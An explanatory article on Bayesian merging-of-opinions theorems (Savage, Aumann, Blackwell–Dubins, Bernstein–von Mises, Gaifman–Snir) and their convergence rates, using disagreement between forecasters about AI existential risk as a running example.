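# Merging of opinions: when Bayesian agents converge, when they do not, and what follows for disputes over AI risk

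## Why would people with different starting beliefs be expected to agree in the end?

Merging of opinions, a topic in probability theory and the philosophy of science, concerns people who start from different probabilities for the same events, see the same evidence, and revise their probabilities by the rules of probability. Several theorems state conditions under which their opinions must come together. The mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published the best known of these in 1962. According to Parmigiani's (2012) summary in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, rational agents who are not too opinionated will agree, given enough data in common.

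The theorems are relevant to any dispute in which people share their evidence and still disagree, such as the dispute over AI risk. Some people who have studied the question assign a high probability to an AI-caused existential catastrophe this century, meaning human extinction or a disaster from which humanity never recovers, while others assign it a very low probability. Whether more evidence should lead the two groups to agree depends on which of the theorems' conditions they meet.

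Many people assume that rational agents who learn the same evidence will resolve their disagreements. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, call this the "optimistic thesis about learning" and think it underlies much of what people do when they argue, mediate, campaign or carry out research. They also argue that the thesis is false as it stands, because even ideally rational people can share any finite amount of evidence and still disagree. The theorems show only that opinions converge in the long run, under certain conditions. The reason to expect even that much is a piece of arithmetic called Bayes's rule.

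### Bayes's rule

A person's prior is the probability that he or she holds before taking in some evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. A Bayesian is someone who, on learning evidence E, takes as the new probability of a hypothesis H the old probability of H given E:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

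The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability of H divided by the probability that H is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Write the definition above once for H and once for its negation, then divide the first by the second. The term P(E) cancels, leaving

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if H is true divided by its probability if H is false.

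Suppose two people disagree about the probability of H, the hypothesis that AI will cause an existential catastrophe this century. One starts at 0.12%, or odds of about 1 to 832, and the other at 20%. These figures are the median answers of two groups of forecasters, one skeptical about AI risk and one concerned about it. They are only illustrative here, because a group's median is not the opinion of any particular person. Suppose both people accept that a particular test result has a probability of 60% if H is true and 30% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 2, so both double their odds when the result comes in. The first person goes from 0.12% to 0.24%, and the second from 20% to 33%.

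Each further piece of evidence multiplies the odds by another likelihood ratio, which has to count only what that piece adds to the earlier evidence. For example, a second news story about an incident that everyone already knows about is about as probable under either hypothesis, so its ratio is close to 1. Multiplying these ratios together gives a single likelihood ratio for all the evidence. Each person's prior enters the calculation only at the start, and both people then multiply their odds by the same combined ratio.

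### What happens to the gap

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In base 2, one unit of log odds is one doubling of the odds. The two people start at −9.70 and −2.00, so they are 7.70 doublings apart. Since they accept the same likelihood ratios, each piece of evidence adds the same amount to both figures, and the distance between them never changes, although the distance between their probabilities does.

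| Combined likelihood ratio | Lower starter | Higher starter | Gap in percentage points | Log odds of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.0012% | 0.25% | 0.25 | −16.34 and −8.64 |
| 1 (no evidence yet) | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 | −9.70 and −2.00 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 71.4% | 70.2 | −6.38 and 1.32 |
| about 58 | 6.5% | 93.5% | 87.0 | −3.85 and 3.85 |
| about 832 | 50% | 99.5% | 49.5 | 0 and 7.70 |
| about 3,330 | 80% | 99.88% | 19.9 | 2.00 and 9.70 |
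| about 82,400 | 99% | 99.995% | 1.0 | 6.63 and 14.33 |

The two people's probabilities converge only because both approach 0 or both approach 1. Doubling the odds raises a probability by many percentage points near 50% but by less than one near 99%. A fixed gap of 7.70 doublings therefore covers most of the probability scale when the two people are on either side of 50%, and very little of it when both are near the same end.

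As evidence for the catastrophe accumulates, the disagreement first gets much worse. It is widest at a combined ratio of about 58, when one person thinks the catastrophe is nearly certain and the other still thinks it unlikely. It does not return to its original size until the ratio reaches about 3,330. Both people move in the same direction throughout, and neither makes a mistake. An observer who saw only the percentages might conclude that the evidence was driving them apart, or that one of them was ignoring it.

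When evidence counts against a catastrophe, the gap between the two people's probabilities shrinks from the start, and they need relatively little evidence to agree. A combined likelihood ratio of about 1/25 puts both below 1%, whereas it takes a ratio of about 82,400 to put both at 99% or above. The difference arises because both start below 50%, one of them far below. If the catastrophe is not coming, and evidence against it is available, they can agree fairly soon. If it is coming, they will disagree more than they did at the start for a long time.

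### If probabilities are personal, what makes science objective?

Convergence became important to statisticians because of a complaint about the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. The American statistician Leonard J. Savage defended this view in the mid-twentieth century, holding that people's choices show their degrees of belief. Someone who would rather have a prize depend on rain tomorrow than on a coin landing heads thinks rain is more probable. The rules of probability keep a person's beliefs consistent with one another, but they do not single out one prior as the right one. On this view, 0.12% and 20% can both be acceptable.

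In the revised edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) described why two rival schools objected to a theory of probability that leaves room for personal differences. One school regards probability as an extension of logic, so that a body of evidence supports a hypothesis to a definite degree, regardless of who assesses it. The other regards probability as a property of physical systems such as coins, and holds that after suitable observations people can no more disagree about it than about the length of a stick they have measured. Members of both schools thought of science as finding out what is probably true by criteria that all reasonable people accept. To them, a theory that allows personal differences seemed at best a way to predict the behavior of unscientific people.

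The traditional way to give everyone the same prior is the principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when nothing favors one over another. Savage saw some truth in it but did not think it could fix a prior, because the answer depends on how the possibilities are counted. In an old example he used, an urn holds two balls, each white or black. If the possibilities are two white, two black, and one of each, a mixed pair has probability 1/3. If they are instead the colors of the first and second balls in order, two of the four cases are mixed, so the probability is 1/2. Savage did not choose between the two answers. Since the principle does not settle even this simple case, there is little hope that it will supply a neutral prior for the future of AI.

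He answered the complaint by saying that the personal view already included every criterion of reasonable judgment he knew of, and that any he had missed could be added. These criteria do not guarantee agreement, and he said that this did not distress him. He thought that at least some of the disagreement in the world is not due to dishonesty, errors in reasoning or poor communication. But he also described how people can come to agree without a rule requiring them to start with the same beliefs. Very different people accept the same probabilities for dice, cards and random numbers, and experimenters in every empirical science can use that agreement by assigning treatments at random. In certain settings, enough evidence is also almost sure to bring any two opinions very close, provided that neither is extreme in a technical sense.

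Savage's proof of the last claim covers a simple case. A person considers a list of hypotheses and makes repeated observations. Under each hypothesis the observations are independent of one another and have the same fixed probabilities every time. The test with a 60% chance of a positive result if H is true, and 30% if it is false, will do as an example. A positive result adds one doubling to the odds. A negative result multiplies them by 40/70, which takes away about 0.81 of a doubling. If H is true, the average change per test is

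0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.81 ≈ +0.28

If H is false, only 30% of results are positive, and the average change is about −0.27 per test. By the law of large numbers, the average over many tests settles near its expected value, so the total rises without limit if H is true and falls without limit if H is false. If H is true, the person with the lower starting belief needs 16.3 doublings to go from 0.12% to 99%, which takes about 59 tests on average at +0.28 per test.

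The drift is generally toward the true hypothesis, not just with these numbers. If H is true, the average of the inverse likelihood ratio over the possible results is 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 7/4 = 1. This average is 1 for any test whose possible results are the same under both hypotheses. Because the logarithm curve bends downward, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio must then be above zero, unless the ratio is 1 for every result. Savage noted that statisticians were coming to call this average logarithm the information in an observation.

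Two exceptions remain. If the two hypotheses give every result the same probability, the observations don't help to choose between them. And if a person's prior for a hypothesis is exactly zero, multiplying it by any ratio leaves it at zero. Savage concluded that, outside these cases, a person about to see abundant relevant data is almost certain to become highly convinced of the truth, and knows this beforehand. If two such people both become highly convinced of the truth, their beliefs must also be close to each other.

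Savage claimed only that evidence leads people to similar opinions, not to the same one, which fits the 7.70 doublings that never go away. He added that for any program of observation fixed in advance, however large, there are pairs of opinions that it cannot be expected to bring close, even though neither opinion is extreme in any precise sense. If a program ends with a combined ratio of 82,400, the two people in the example reach 99% and 99.995%, but a third person who started at one in a billion reaches only about 0.008%. Enough evidence would persuade that person too, but how much is enough depends on the prior, so no amount of data set in advance will be enough for everybody.

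In 1963 the psychologists Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman joined Savage in making the case to other psychologists. Their principle of stable estimation specifies when a prior that treats all values of an unknown quantity alike can replace a person's actual prior with little harm. The data must be informative enough, and the actual prior must be neither too small in the region the data favor nor too sharply peaked elsewhere. Under these conditions, even a strongly biased prior has little effect on the conclusion.

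A coin with an unknown bias shows the effect. One person begins as if he had already seen 2 heads and 8 tails, and so gives heads a 20% probability on the next toss. Another begins as if she had seen 8 heads and 2 tails, and gives it 80%. Each then adds the real tosses to the imagined ones. After n tosses the gap between their estimates is 6/(10 + n), however the coin lands. That is 30 percentage points after 10 tosses and 0.6 of a point after 1,000. Both estimates converge on the coin's actual frequency of heads, which can be 56% as easily as 0 or 100%. The question about AI is different because a catastrophe this century either happens or does not, so two people who disagree about it are not estimating a frequency that they could watch settle down.

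### Aumann's theorem is about a different situation

Discussions of rational disagreement often cite another result, the agreement theorem that the game theorist Robert Aumann published in 1976. It applies to two people with the same prior and different private information, whereas the theorems on merging apply to people with different priors and shared evidence. Aumann showed that if the two people's posteriors for an event are common knowledge (each knows the other's posterior, knows that the other knows his own, and so on without end), the posteriors must be equal.

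Under Aumann's assumptions, people can reach agreement by announcing their probabilities, because the announcements reveal private information. Suppose Jane and James each toss a fair coin in private, and both coins land heads. Each then assigns probability 1/2 to both coins being heads. When Jane announces her probability, James learns that her coin landed heads, because with tails she would have said zero. Jane learns the same about his coin from his announcement, and both raise their probability to 100%.

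The proof uses the common prior only in its last step. Everything that is common knowledge between Jane and James amounts to a single event. That event divides into the separate pieces of information Jane might have had, and her posterior is the same on each, so her probability given the whole event is that number too. James's information divides the same event differently, but the same reasoning applies to his posterior. Both posteriors are therefore probabilities of the same claim given the same event, so they must be equal if Jane and James began with the same prior, but need not be otherwise.

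The two people at 0.12% and 20% can therefore tell each other their figures, and neither will have reason to change theirs. They already share their evidence and know that their priors differ, so they learn nothing new from the exchange. Some philosophers would reply that disagreement with an equally capable person is evidence that one has made a mistake. Nielsen and Stewart point out that this reply depends on the optimistic thesis. If two people can see the same evidence, reason correctly and still differ, then their disagreement need not show that either has made a mistake.

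### Endless evidence and the words "almost surely"

No finite body of evidence is enough to bring every pair of people into agreement, so the theorems are about infinite streams of observations. Nobody will ever see an infinite stream, but assuming one makes it possible to state what happens eventually. If two people's opinions merge, then for any gap, however small, there is a time after which their opinions stay closer together than that. This alone doesn't determine when that time comes.

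Most of these results also hold only "almost surely", which means with probability 1. They may fail in some possible cases, as long as the total probability of those cases is zero. For example, if H is true, the test described above could still come up negative every time, forever, and mislead everyone who relied on it. Twenty negative results in a row have a probability of about one in 90 million, and the probability of a longer run shrinks toward zero as the run grows, so an endless run has probability zero.

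A probability of 1 is always relative to someone's beliefs, and in these theorems they may be the agent's own. If the two people expect an endless series of such tests, both are certain that they will come to agree, but they disagree about where. The first gives a 99.88% chance that both will end with a probability of catastrophe near zero. The second gives that outcome an 80% chance, and gives a 20% chance that both will end up nearly certain of catastrophe. Both expect the evidence to determine which of them moves further.

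Savage's proof needs a list of hypotheses, and observations that repeat under fixed chances, like coin tosses. Little of the evidence about AI comes in that form. Blackwell and Dubins replaced both requirements with a condition called absolute continuity, which roughly means that neither person gives probability zero to anything the other thinks possible.

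## What does the Blackwell–Dubins theorem prove?

The condition Blackwell and Dubins used applies in one direction at a time and concerns events in an endless stream of observations. Suppose Petra and Quentin watch such a stream together, and each observation is a 0 or a 1. (The theorem also covers observations with many more possible values.) A probability assignment on the stream gives a probability to every finite history, such as 01 or 0110. These probabilities must be consistent with each other. For example, the probabilities of 010 and 011 must sum to the probability of 01. They also fix the probabilities of events that no finite history settles, such as 1 appearing infinitely often or the proportion of 1s approaching a half.

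Petra's assignment is P and Quentin's is Q. After each observation, both use Bayes's rule to update their opinions about the whole remaining stream. Unlike in Savage's proof, the observations can depend on one another in any way, and their chances can change over time.

### Absolute continuity

Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P when every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. This means that if Quentin gives an event positive probability, Petra does too.

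Petra and Quentin assign probabilities to a single roll of a die. Petra thinks the die is fair. Quentin is sure that it has no six, and gives each of the other five faces a probability of 1/5. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P because Petra rules out no face, but P is not absolutely continuous with respect to Q because a six has probability 1/6 for Petra and zero for Quentin. If a six came up, Quentin could not apply Bayes's rule, since he would have to divide by zero.

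For an endless stream of observations, absolute continuity can fail even if neither agent rules out any finite history. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives an example with two coins. Suppose Petra is certain that each observation is a 1 with probability 2/3, independently of the others, and Quentin is certain that the probability is 1/3. Neither rules out any finite history, since both give every history of length n a probability of at least (1/3)ⁿ. But Quentin gives probability 1, and Petra probability 0, to the event that 1s make up at most half of the stream in the long run, so absolute continuity fails.

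Petra meets the condition if she gives a probability of even 1% to Quentin's whole outlook being right. Her opinion is then P = 0.01 × Q + 0.99 × R, where R stands for everything else she considers. P(A) is at least 0.01 × Q(A) for every event A, so P(A) can be zero only if Q(A) is zero too. Game theorists say that such an opinion contains a grain of truth, and Leike shows that this is more than absolute continuity requires. If two people share Savage's list of hypotheses and both give every hypothesis some probability, each person's opinion also meets the condition relative to the other's.

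### Total variation distance

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap between their probabilities for any single event. In the die example it is 1/6, the gap for a six. When the outcomes can be listed, as they can here, we can also compute the distance by taking the outcomes to which Quentin gives more probability than Petra does and adding up the differences. He gives each of five faces 1/5 instead of 1/6, and the five differences of 1/30 add up to 1/6.

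A distance of 0 means that the two people agree about everything. A distance of 1 means that one of them is certain of an event to which the other gives probability zero, and mathematicians then call the two assignments mutually singular. In an endless stream, "any single event" includes events in the remote future and events that depend on the whole sequence. The coins with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 are at distance 1, although Petra and Quentin differ by only 33 percentage points about the next observation. If the distance is 0.01, they differ by at most one percentage point on every event.

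### The statement of the theorem

Let dₙ be the total variation distance between Petra's and Quentin's probabilities for the rest of the stream after both have seen the same first n observations. Blackwell and Dubins proved the following:

If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then dₙ goes to zero with Q-probability 1.

Quentin is therefore certain that he and Petra will come to agree, but Petra need not be. An exercise in the online QuantEcon lecture *Merging of Opinions* gives an example. Quentin and Petra watch tosses of a coin whose bias, meaning its probability of heads, is unknown. Petra thinks every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely, while Quentin thinks every bias between 0 and 1/2 is equally likely and rules out anything higher. Quentin's prior is Petra's prior restricted to the lower half, so the distance between their opinions always equals Petra's current probability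 that the bias is above 1/2. That probability goes to 0 if the bias is below 1/2, so their opinions merge, and to 1 if the bias is above 1/2, so they end up completely opposed. Quentin is certain that they will merge, but Petra initially gives each outcome a probability of 1/2. Both can be certain of merging only if absolute continuity holds in both directions.

Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) point out in *Merging and Testing Opinions* that the theorem can be interpreted in two ways. P and Q can be the opinions of two people, in which case the theorem is about agreement. Q can also be the process that actually generates the observations, and then the theorem is about accuracy. A person whose opinion leaves open everything the process can produce will eventually predict it almost perfectly. Pomatto and colleagues also show that absolute continuity is close to necessary. If Petra gives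 every finite history a positive probability, and Quentin expects their opinions to merge, then Q must be absolutely continuous with respect to P.

The theorem also assumes countable additivity, which means that for any infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens equals the sum of their separate probabilities. This assumption lets the probabilities of finite histories determine the probabilities of all other events. Most mathematicians routinely assume it, but Savage's axioms do not require it, and Pomatto and colleagues show that the theorem can fail without it.

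Suppose two opinions give the same probability to every finite history but differ about some event that no finite history settles. A third person, unsure which is right, averages them. Her average gives positive probability to every event that either opinion does. But no observation favors one opinion over the other, so she never moves closer to either. Savage's axioms alone therefore do not guarantee the convergence that many Bayesians cite when critics call their probabilities subjective.

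### The proof

The proof, in the form that QuantEcon gives, follows a single number as the observations come in. This is the likelihood ratio between the two opinions:

Zₙ = Q(the first n observations) / P(the first n observations)

Petra never expects this ratio to change. Let h be the history so far. She gives the next observation x a probability of P(hx)/P(h), and if x occurs the ratio becomes Q(hx)/P(hx). Her expectation of the next ratio is the sum, over the possible values of x, of the product of the two:

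Σ [P(hx)/P(h)] × [Q(hx)/P(hx)] = Σ Q(hx)/P(h) = Q(h)/P(h) = Zₙ

For example, suppose Petra thinks the next observation has a 1/2 probability of being a 1, and Quentin thinks the probability is 3/4. A 1 would multiply the ratio by 1.5, and a 0 would multiply it by 0.5. Petra thinks these are equally likely, so she expects the ratio to stay the same on average. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The standard example is a gambler's fortune in a fair game.

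The mathematician Joseph Doob proved that a martingale that cannot fall below zero converges to a finite limit with probability 1. We can see why by treating the ratio as the price of a share. Petra buys a share whenever the price falls to 1 or below, and sells it when the price rises to 2 or above. Each round trip earns her at least 1, and the most she can lose is 1, on a share she hasn't yet sold. Since the game is fair, her expected profit is zero, so the expected number of round trips is at most one. With probability 1, the price therefore eventually stops swinging between 1 and 2, and the same argument works for any other pair of levels.

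Call the limit Z. If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, Z contains everything needed to turn Petra's opinion into Quentin's. For any event A in the stream,

Q(A) = E_P[Z × 1_A]

where E_P is the expectation according to Petra's probabilities, and 1_A equals 1 if A happens and 0 if it does not. In addition, Zₙ is always Petra's current expectation of Z.

Both facts depend on absolute continuity, as the coins with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 show. With those coins, each 0 doubles the ratio and each 1 halves it. Petra assigns probability 1/3 to a 0, so the ratio is still a martingale for her: 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1. But she expects twice as many halvings as doublings, so she is certain that the ratio will go to zero. With Z equal to zero, the formula would give every event a Q-probability of zero, which is impossible.

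Quentin is certain that the ratio converges and that its limit Z is above zero. Petra gives probability zero to the ratio's failing to converge, so by absolute continuity Quentin does too. By the formula, his probability that Z = 0 is Petra's expectation of Z counted only over sequences where Z = 0, which is zero.

The distance dₙ can now be written in terms of the ratio and its limit. After n observations, Quentin's probability for a future event A is Petra's current expectation of (Z/Zₙ) × 1_A. The gap between his probability and hers is therefore her expectation of (Z/Zₙ − 1) × 1_A. It is largest when A contains exactly those sequences on which Z will end up above the present value of the ratio. Because Z/Zₙ − 1 has an expectation of zero, its positive part accounts for half of its average size, and

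dₙ = E_P[ |Z − Zₙ| given the first n observations ] / (2Zₙ)

The denominator approaches 2Z, which is above zero, so the distance dₙ goes to zero if the numerator does. The difference between Z and Zₙ goes to zero, but this is not enough. Petra's expectation of that difference could stay large if she gave small probabilities to enormous values of Z, so we split Z at a cap M. The part below the cap is bounded, so its expected difference goes to zero. The part above the cap adds at most twice Petra's expectation of the excess of Z over M, and that expectation converges to the actual excess. Z is finite on any particular sequence, so we can choose M above it, which makes the actual excess zero. The numerator therefore goes to zero, and so does dₙ.

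Once the ratio has settled, a new observation hardly changes it. That is possible only if Petra and Quentin assign almost the same probability to each new observation, so they now make almost the same predictions.

The proof does not require the distance to shrink at every step, and QuantEcon gives an example in which it grows. Petra gives each of five possible sequences a probability of 20%, while Quentin gives them 0%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 40%, so the distance is 0.2. The first observation reveals whether the sequence is one of the first two or one of the last three. If it is one of the first two, the distance rises to 0.5; otherwise it falls to 1/6. On average, Petra expects the distance to rise to 0.3, and Quentin expects it to rise to 0.23. The second observation will reveal the sequence and end the disagreement.

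### A coin of unknown bias

In QuantEcon's main example, the two people start with very different beliefs about a coin's bias p. Each has a prior of the form Beta(a, b), where a and b are the numbers of imagined heads and tails, as in the previous section's coin example. The prior density of p is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, and after k heads in n tosses the distribution becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k).

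Quentin starts with Beta(1, 8) and gives the first toss an 11% probability of heads. Petra starts with Beta(8, 1) and gives it 89%. They disagree even more about the long run. Quentin gives a 0.4% probability to heads making up more than half of all tosses, and Petra gives this 99.6%, so the total variation distance is 0.99. Still, both densities are above zero for every bias between 0 and 1, so absolute continuity holds in both directions and both people are certain that their opinions will merge.

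QuantEcon simulated 600 tosses of a coin with a 65% probability of heads, and 64.3% of them were heads. After those tosses, Quentin gives the next toss a 63.5% probability of heads and Petra gives it 64.7%. The gap between their forecasts has fallen from 78 percentage points to about 1, but the total variation distance has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23.

The two measures differ so much because an endless run of tosses would reveal the coin's bias exactly. A disagreement about the whole future therefore includes all the remaining disagreement about the bias. Each person is now unsure of the bias by only about two percentage points either way, so a one-point difference between their estimates is still significant. They differ most on whether heads will make up more than about 64.1% of all tosses in the long run. Quentin gives this a probability of roughly 38% and Petra roughly 61%. The distance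 keeps falling, but slowly, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tosses.

The likelihood ratio also behaves as it does in the proof. After 600 tosses, the observed sequence is about 59 times as probable under Petra's prior as under Quentin's. She gained this advantage early, when she expected heads and he did not. If the tosses continued, the ratio would settle at about 76 to 1, which is (0.65/0.35)⁷. Petra would keep her advantage, but it would not grow much more because both would be making nearly the same predictions.

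### Why a coin of one fixed bias needs a different theorem

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not strictly apply to those 600 tosses. QuantEcon fixed the bias at 65% before tossing the coin, so the proportion of heads approaches 65% with probability 1. Petra and Quentin both give that event probability zero, because each spreads a smooth density over all the possible biases, leaving no probability for any single one. Both assign probability 1 to their opinions merging, but that allows exceptions with probability zero, and any one fixed bias might be among them.

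If the coin's bias had been drawn at random from Quentin's prior, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem would apply, and opinions would merge for almost every bias. Proving that they merge for this particular coin requires another result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. In a well-behaved problem like this one, if the prior is smooth and positive around the true bias, the posterior approaches a normal (bell-shaped) curve centered on the observed proportion of heads, with variance p(1 − p)/n. Neither the center nor the variance depends on the prior, so Petra's and Quentin's posteriors approach the same curve in total variation distance, and therefore each other.

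The fixed coin shows how Pomatto and colleagues' two interpretations differ. Petra and Quentin merge with each other, but neither merges with the coin's true probabilities. However many tosses they see, both still give probability zero to a long-run proportion of exactly 65%. Its true probability is 1, so the distance between each person's probabilities and the true ones stays at 1. Their forecasts of the next toss nevertheless converge on 65%. This is weak merging, in which people come to agree about the next observation, or the next few, whether or not they come to agree about the whole future. Either of them would merge with the truth in the stronger sense if they had initially given some probability, however small, to a bias of exactly 65%.

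### Agreeing about observations and agreeing about hypotheses

The condition in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem and the agreement that follows from it both concern events in the stream of observations. The theorem does not prove that people who share enough evidence will come to agree about what produces those observations.

Suppose a box shows a red or a green light every morning. One hypothesis is that a mechanism inside the box tosses a fair coin each time, and the other is that the box reads the colors from a long table filled in earlier by tossing a fair coin. Any given sequence of colors is equally likely under both hypotheses. Petra gives the first hypothesis 90% and Quentin gives it 10%, but they agree about the probability of every future light. The total variation distance between their opinions about the sequence is therefore zero before they have seen anything, and the theorem's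 conclusion holds trivially, even though they will always disagree about the mechanism.

People can also agree on the probability of every observation while their views of a hypothesis move apart. Recall the test from the previous section, which comes out positive with probability 60% if a hypothesis H is true and 30% if it is false. Suppose Petra accepts these figures, but Quentin thinks the probability is 30% if H is true and 60% if it is false. Both start by giving H a probability of 50%. Each then thinks it equally likely that the tests will come out positive 60% of the time or 30% of the time. They therefore assign the same probability to every possible sequence of results, and they keep making the same predictions as results come in. But if 60% of a long series of tests come out positive, Petra becomes nearly certain that H is true and Quentin becomes nearly certain that it is false.

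Agreement about a hypothesis requires two assumptions beyond those needed for agreement about observations, and textbook versions of the theorem usually include at least one of them. In the graduate lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, Liang (2022) considers people who have different priors over an unknown quantity θ, such as the bias of a coin, but accept the same likelihoods, meaning that they agree on how probable each observation is for each value of θ. If their priors over θ are absolutely continuous with respect to each other, their probabilities for the observations are too. An event in the stream of observations has probability zero for Petra only if it has probability zero under almost every value of θ, by her prior. Since she and Quentin assign probability zero to the same sets of values, the event also has probability zero for him, so the theorem applies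 and their forecasts merge.

This result does not assume that anyone can find out what θ is. For agreement about θ itself, Liang adds the condition that no two values of θ give the observations the same probabilities. A hypothesis is then identified, meaning that an unlimited stream of the available evidence would reveal whether it is true. The coin meets this condition because its bias is the proportion of heads in the long run, so people who agree about all future observations also agree about the bias. The box with the colored lights does not meet it. In the example of the reversed test, the observations reveal which of two frequencies is the real one, but Petra and Quentin attach opposite meanings to it because they do not share likelihoods.

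In their version of the theorem, Nielsen and Stewart state the same condition by requiring the shared evidence to be "complete", which means that it eventually settles every event about which the two people have opinions. If they have opinions only about observations, completeness is easy to satisfy, but merging then implies nothing about theories. If they also have opinions about theories, completeness amounts to assuming that the evidence will settle which theory is true. Anyone who cites the theorem in a dispute over a theory has to defend that assumption separately.

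### Convergence to the truth

Related results concern one person's convergence to the truth. Paul Lévy proved that, as information accumulates, a person's expectation of a fixed quantity converges with probability 1 to the expectation they would have if they had all the information. If the complete stream settles whether an event A happens, the probability of A given all the information is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Petra can therefore be certain that her probability for A will approach 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false. The proof of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem also uses Lévy's result to show that the likelihood ratio converges to the right limit.

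Convergence to the truth does not require absolute continuity, because Petra's certainty that she will converge is relative only to her own probabilities. It also does not guarantee agreement. In the example of the coins with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, Quentin always gives probability 1, and Petra always gives probability 0, to the event that 1s make up at most half of the stream, so each is already certain of having the truth. Nielsen and Stewart quote the philosopher Clark Glymour, who says the theorem establishes only that rational Bayesians are certain they will reach the truth, not that they will reach it.

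Merging is also uniform across events, while convergence to the truth may not be. By Lévy's result, for each event there is a time after which Petra's probability stays within one percentage point of the truth, but that time can differ between events, and there may be no single time that works for all of them. There is none for the coin of unknown bias, because whatever the long-run proportion of heads turns out to be, Petra always gives probability zero to its being exactly that number. When opinions merge, there is a time after which Petra and Quentin stay within one point of each other on every event. This holds for the coin too, because Quentin also gives that exact number probability zero.

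In 1949, Doob extended convergence to the truth from events to hypotheses. In Liang's presentation, the observations are independent given θ, and no two values of θ give them the same probabilities. The posterior then concentrates around the true value of θ, for all values except possibly a set whose total prior probability is zero. Two people who both converge on the truth about θ must also converge with each other.

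Liang warns that the exception is less harmless than it sounds. Someone who is certain from the start that θ is zero will never learn any other value, yet the theorem still holds for that person because their prior gives all the other values a combined probability of zero. The exceptions can also matter with less extreme priors. In 1986, the statisticians Persi Diaconis and David Freedman studied problems with infinitely many unknown quantities and found cases in which the posterior fails to settle on the truth even though the prior does not exclude the region around it.

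In 1982, Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a theorem that covers both convergence and merging for a formal logical language. Nielsen and Stewart count it among the classic versions of the merging theorem. Gaifman and Snir assigned probabilities to the sentences of a language that includes arithmetic, so a general theory has a probability just as a report of a single observation does. The evidence is a list of sentences, and a person learns one by one whether each is true.

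If that list distinguishes any two possible worlds that the language can describe, then with probability 1 the person's probability for every sentence approaches 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Two people who give probability zero to the same sentences also merge. Because the language includes theories, this result comes closer than the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to what people hope for from shared evidence. But it again requires identification, since the evidence must distinguish the possible worlds. The theorem does not apply to two theories that imply the same answer for every sentence on the list, as the two hypotheses about the colored lights do.

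## If the conditions hold, how soon and how surely do opinions merge?

Two people can satisfy the conditions of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem and still get no closer to agreement for an arbitrarily long time. Suppose Petra is certain that a coin is fair. Quentin is certain that it is fair for the first 1,000 tosses, lands heads with probability 2/3 for the next 1,000, and is fair after that. They disagree about only 1,000 tosses, and neither rules out any result of those tosses, so absolute continuity holds in both directions. Their predictions are identical after toss 2,000, but nothing they see in the first 1,000 tosses brings them closer. During those tosses, the total variation distance between their predictions stays above 0.999, because Petra is almost sure that heads will make up less than 58% of the second 1,000 tosses, and Quentin is almost sure that they will make up more. If Quentin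 expected the change after a million tosses instead, their predictions would get no closer during that first million.

The theorem therefore cannot specify how quickly opinions merge. QuantEcon uses the proof to derive an exact expression for the expected distance. Quentin's expectation of the distance after n observations is half of Petra's expectation of the gap between the current likelihood ratio and its limit. Opinions merge as fast as that ratio converges, and absolute continuity does not determine the rate.

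### How many observations it takes

The coin of unknown bias is a fairly easy case. Quentin began with 1 imagined head and 8 imagined tails, and Petra with 8 heads and 1 tail, so after n real tosses their probabilities of heads on the next toss differ by 7/(n + 9).

Their disagreement about the whole future shrinks more slowly, because it depends on the size of that gap compared with how unsure each of them is about the bias. The uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so the ratio of the two does too. For a coin with a 65% probability of heads, the uncertainty (one standard deviation) is about 0.477/√n. Treating both posteriors as normal curves gives

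dₙ ≈ (7/n) / (√(2π) × 0.477/√n) ≈ 5.85/√n

QuantEcon checked this approximation against exact averages for up to 10,000 tosses. The table uses the exact averages in every row except the last, which uses the approximation.

| Tosses | Gap on the next toss (percentage points) | Distance over the whole future |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 | 0.52 |
| 500 | 1.4 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
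| 342,000 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

After 131 tosses, Petra's and Quentin's probabilities for the next toss are within 5 percentage points of each other. It takes about 13,700 tosses for their probabilities to be that close for every future event. Anyone making a decision with them should therefore ask which of these disagreements the decision depends on. A bet on the next few tosses needs only weak merging, which comes much sooner.

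If the decision is due after ten tosses, Petra and Quentin will not have reached either kind of agreement. Their forecasts for the next toss will still be 37 points apart, mostly because of what they believed at the start. Their priors are also weak, each worth only nine tosses. If each had a hundred times as many imagined tosses in the same proportions, they would start with the same forecasts of 11% and 89%, but they would need about 69,100 tosses, instead of 691, to come within one point on the next toss. These figures assume that both people accept the same likelihoods, and agreement can take longer if they are unsure what the evidence means.

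Merging is slower still when the event is rare. QuantEcon drew 80 biases at random from Quentin's prior, which favors coins that seldom land heads, and simulated 2,000 tosses of each coin. The distance averaged 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. The five coins on which opinions merged most slowly all had a probability of heads below 0.4%. Petra's prior gives such coins so little weight that she needs a lot of evidence to take them seriously.

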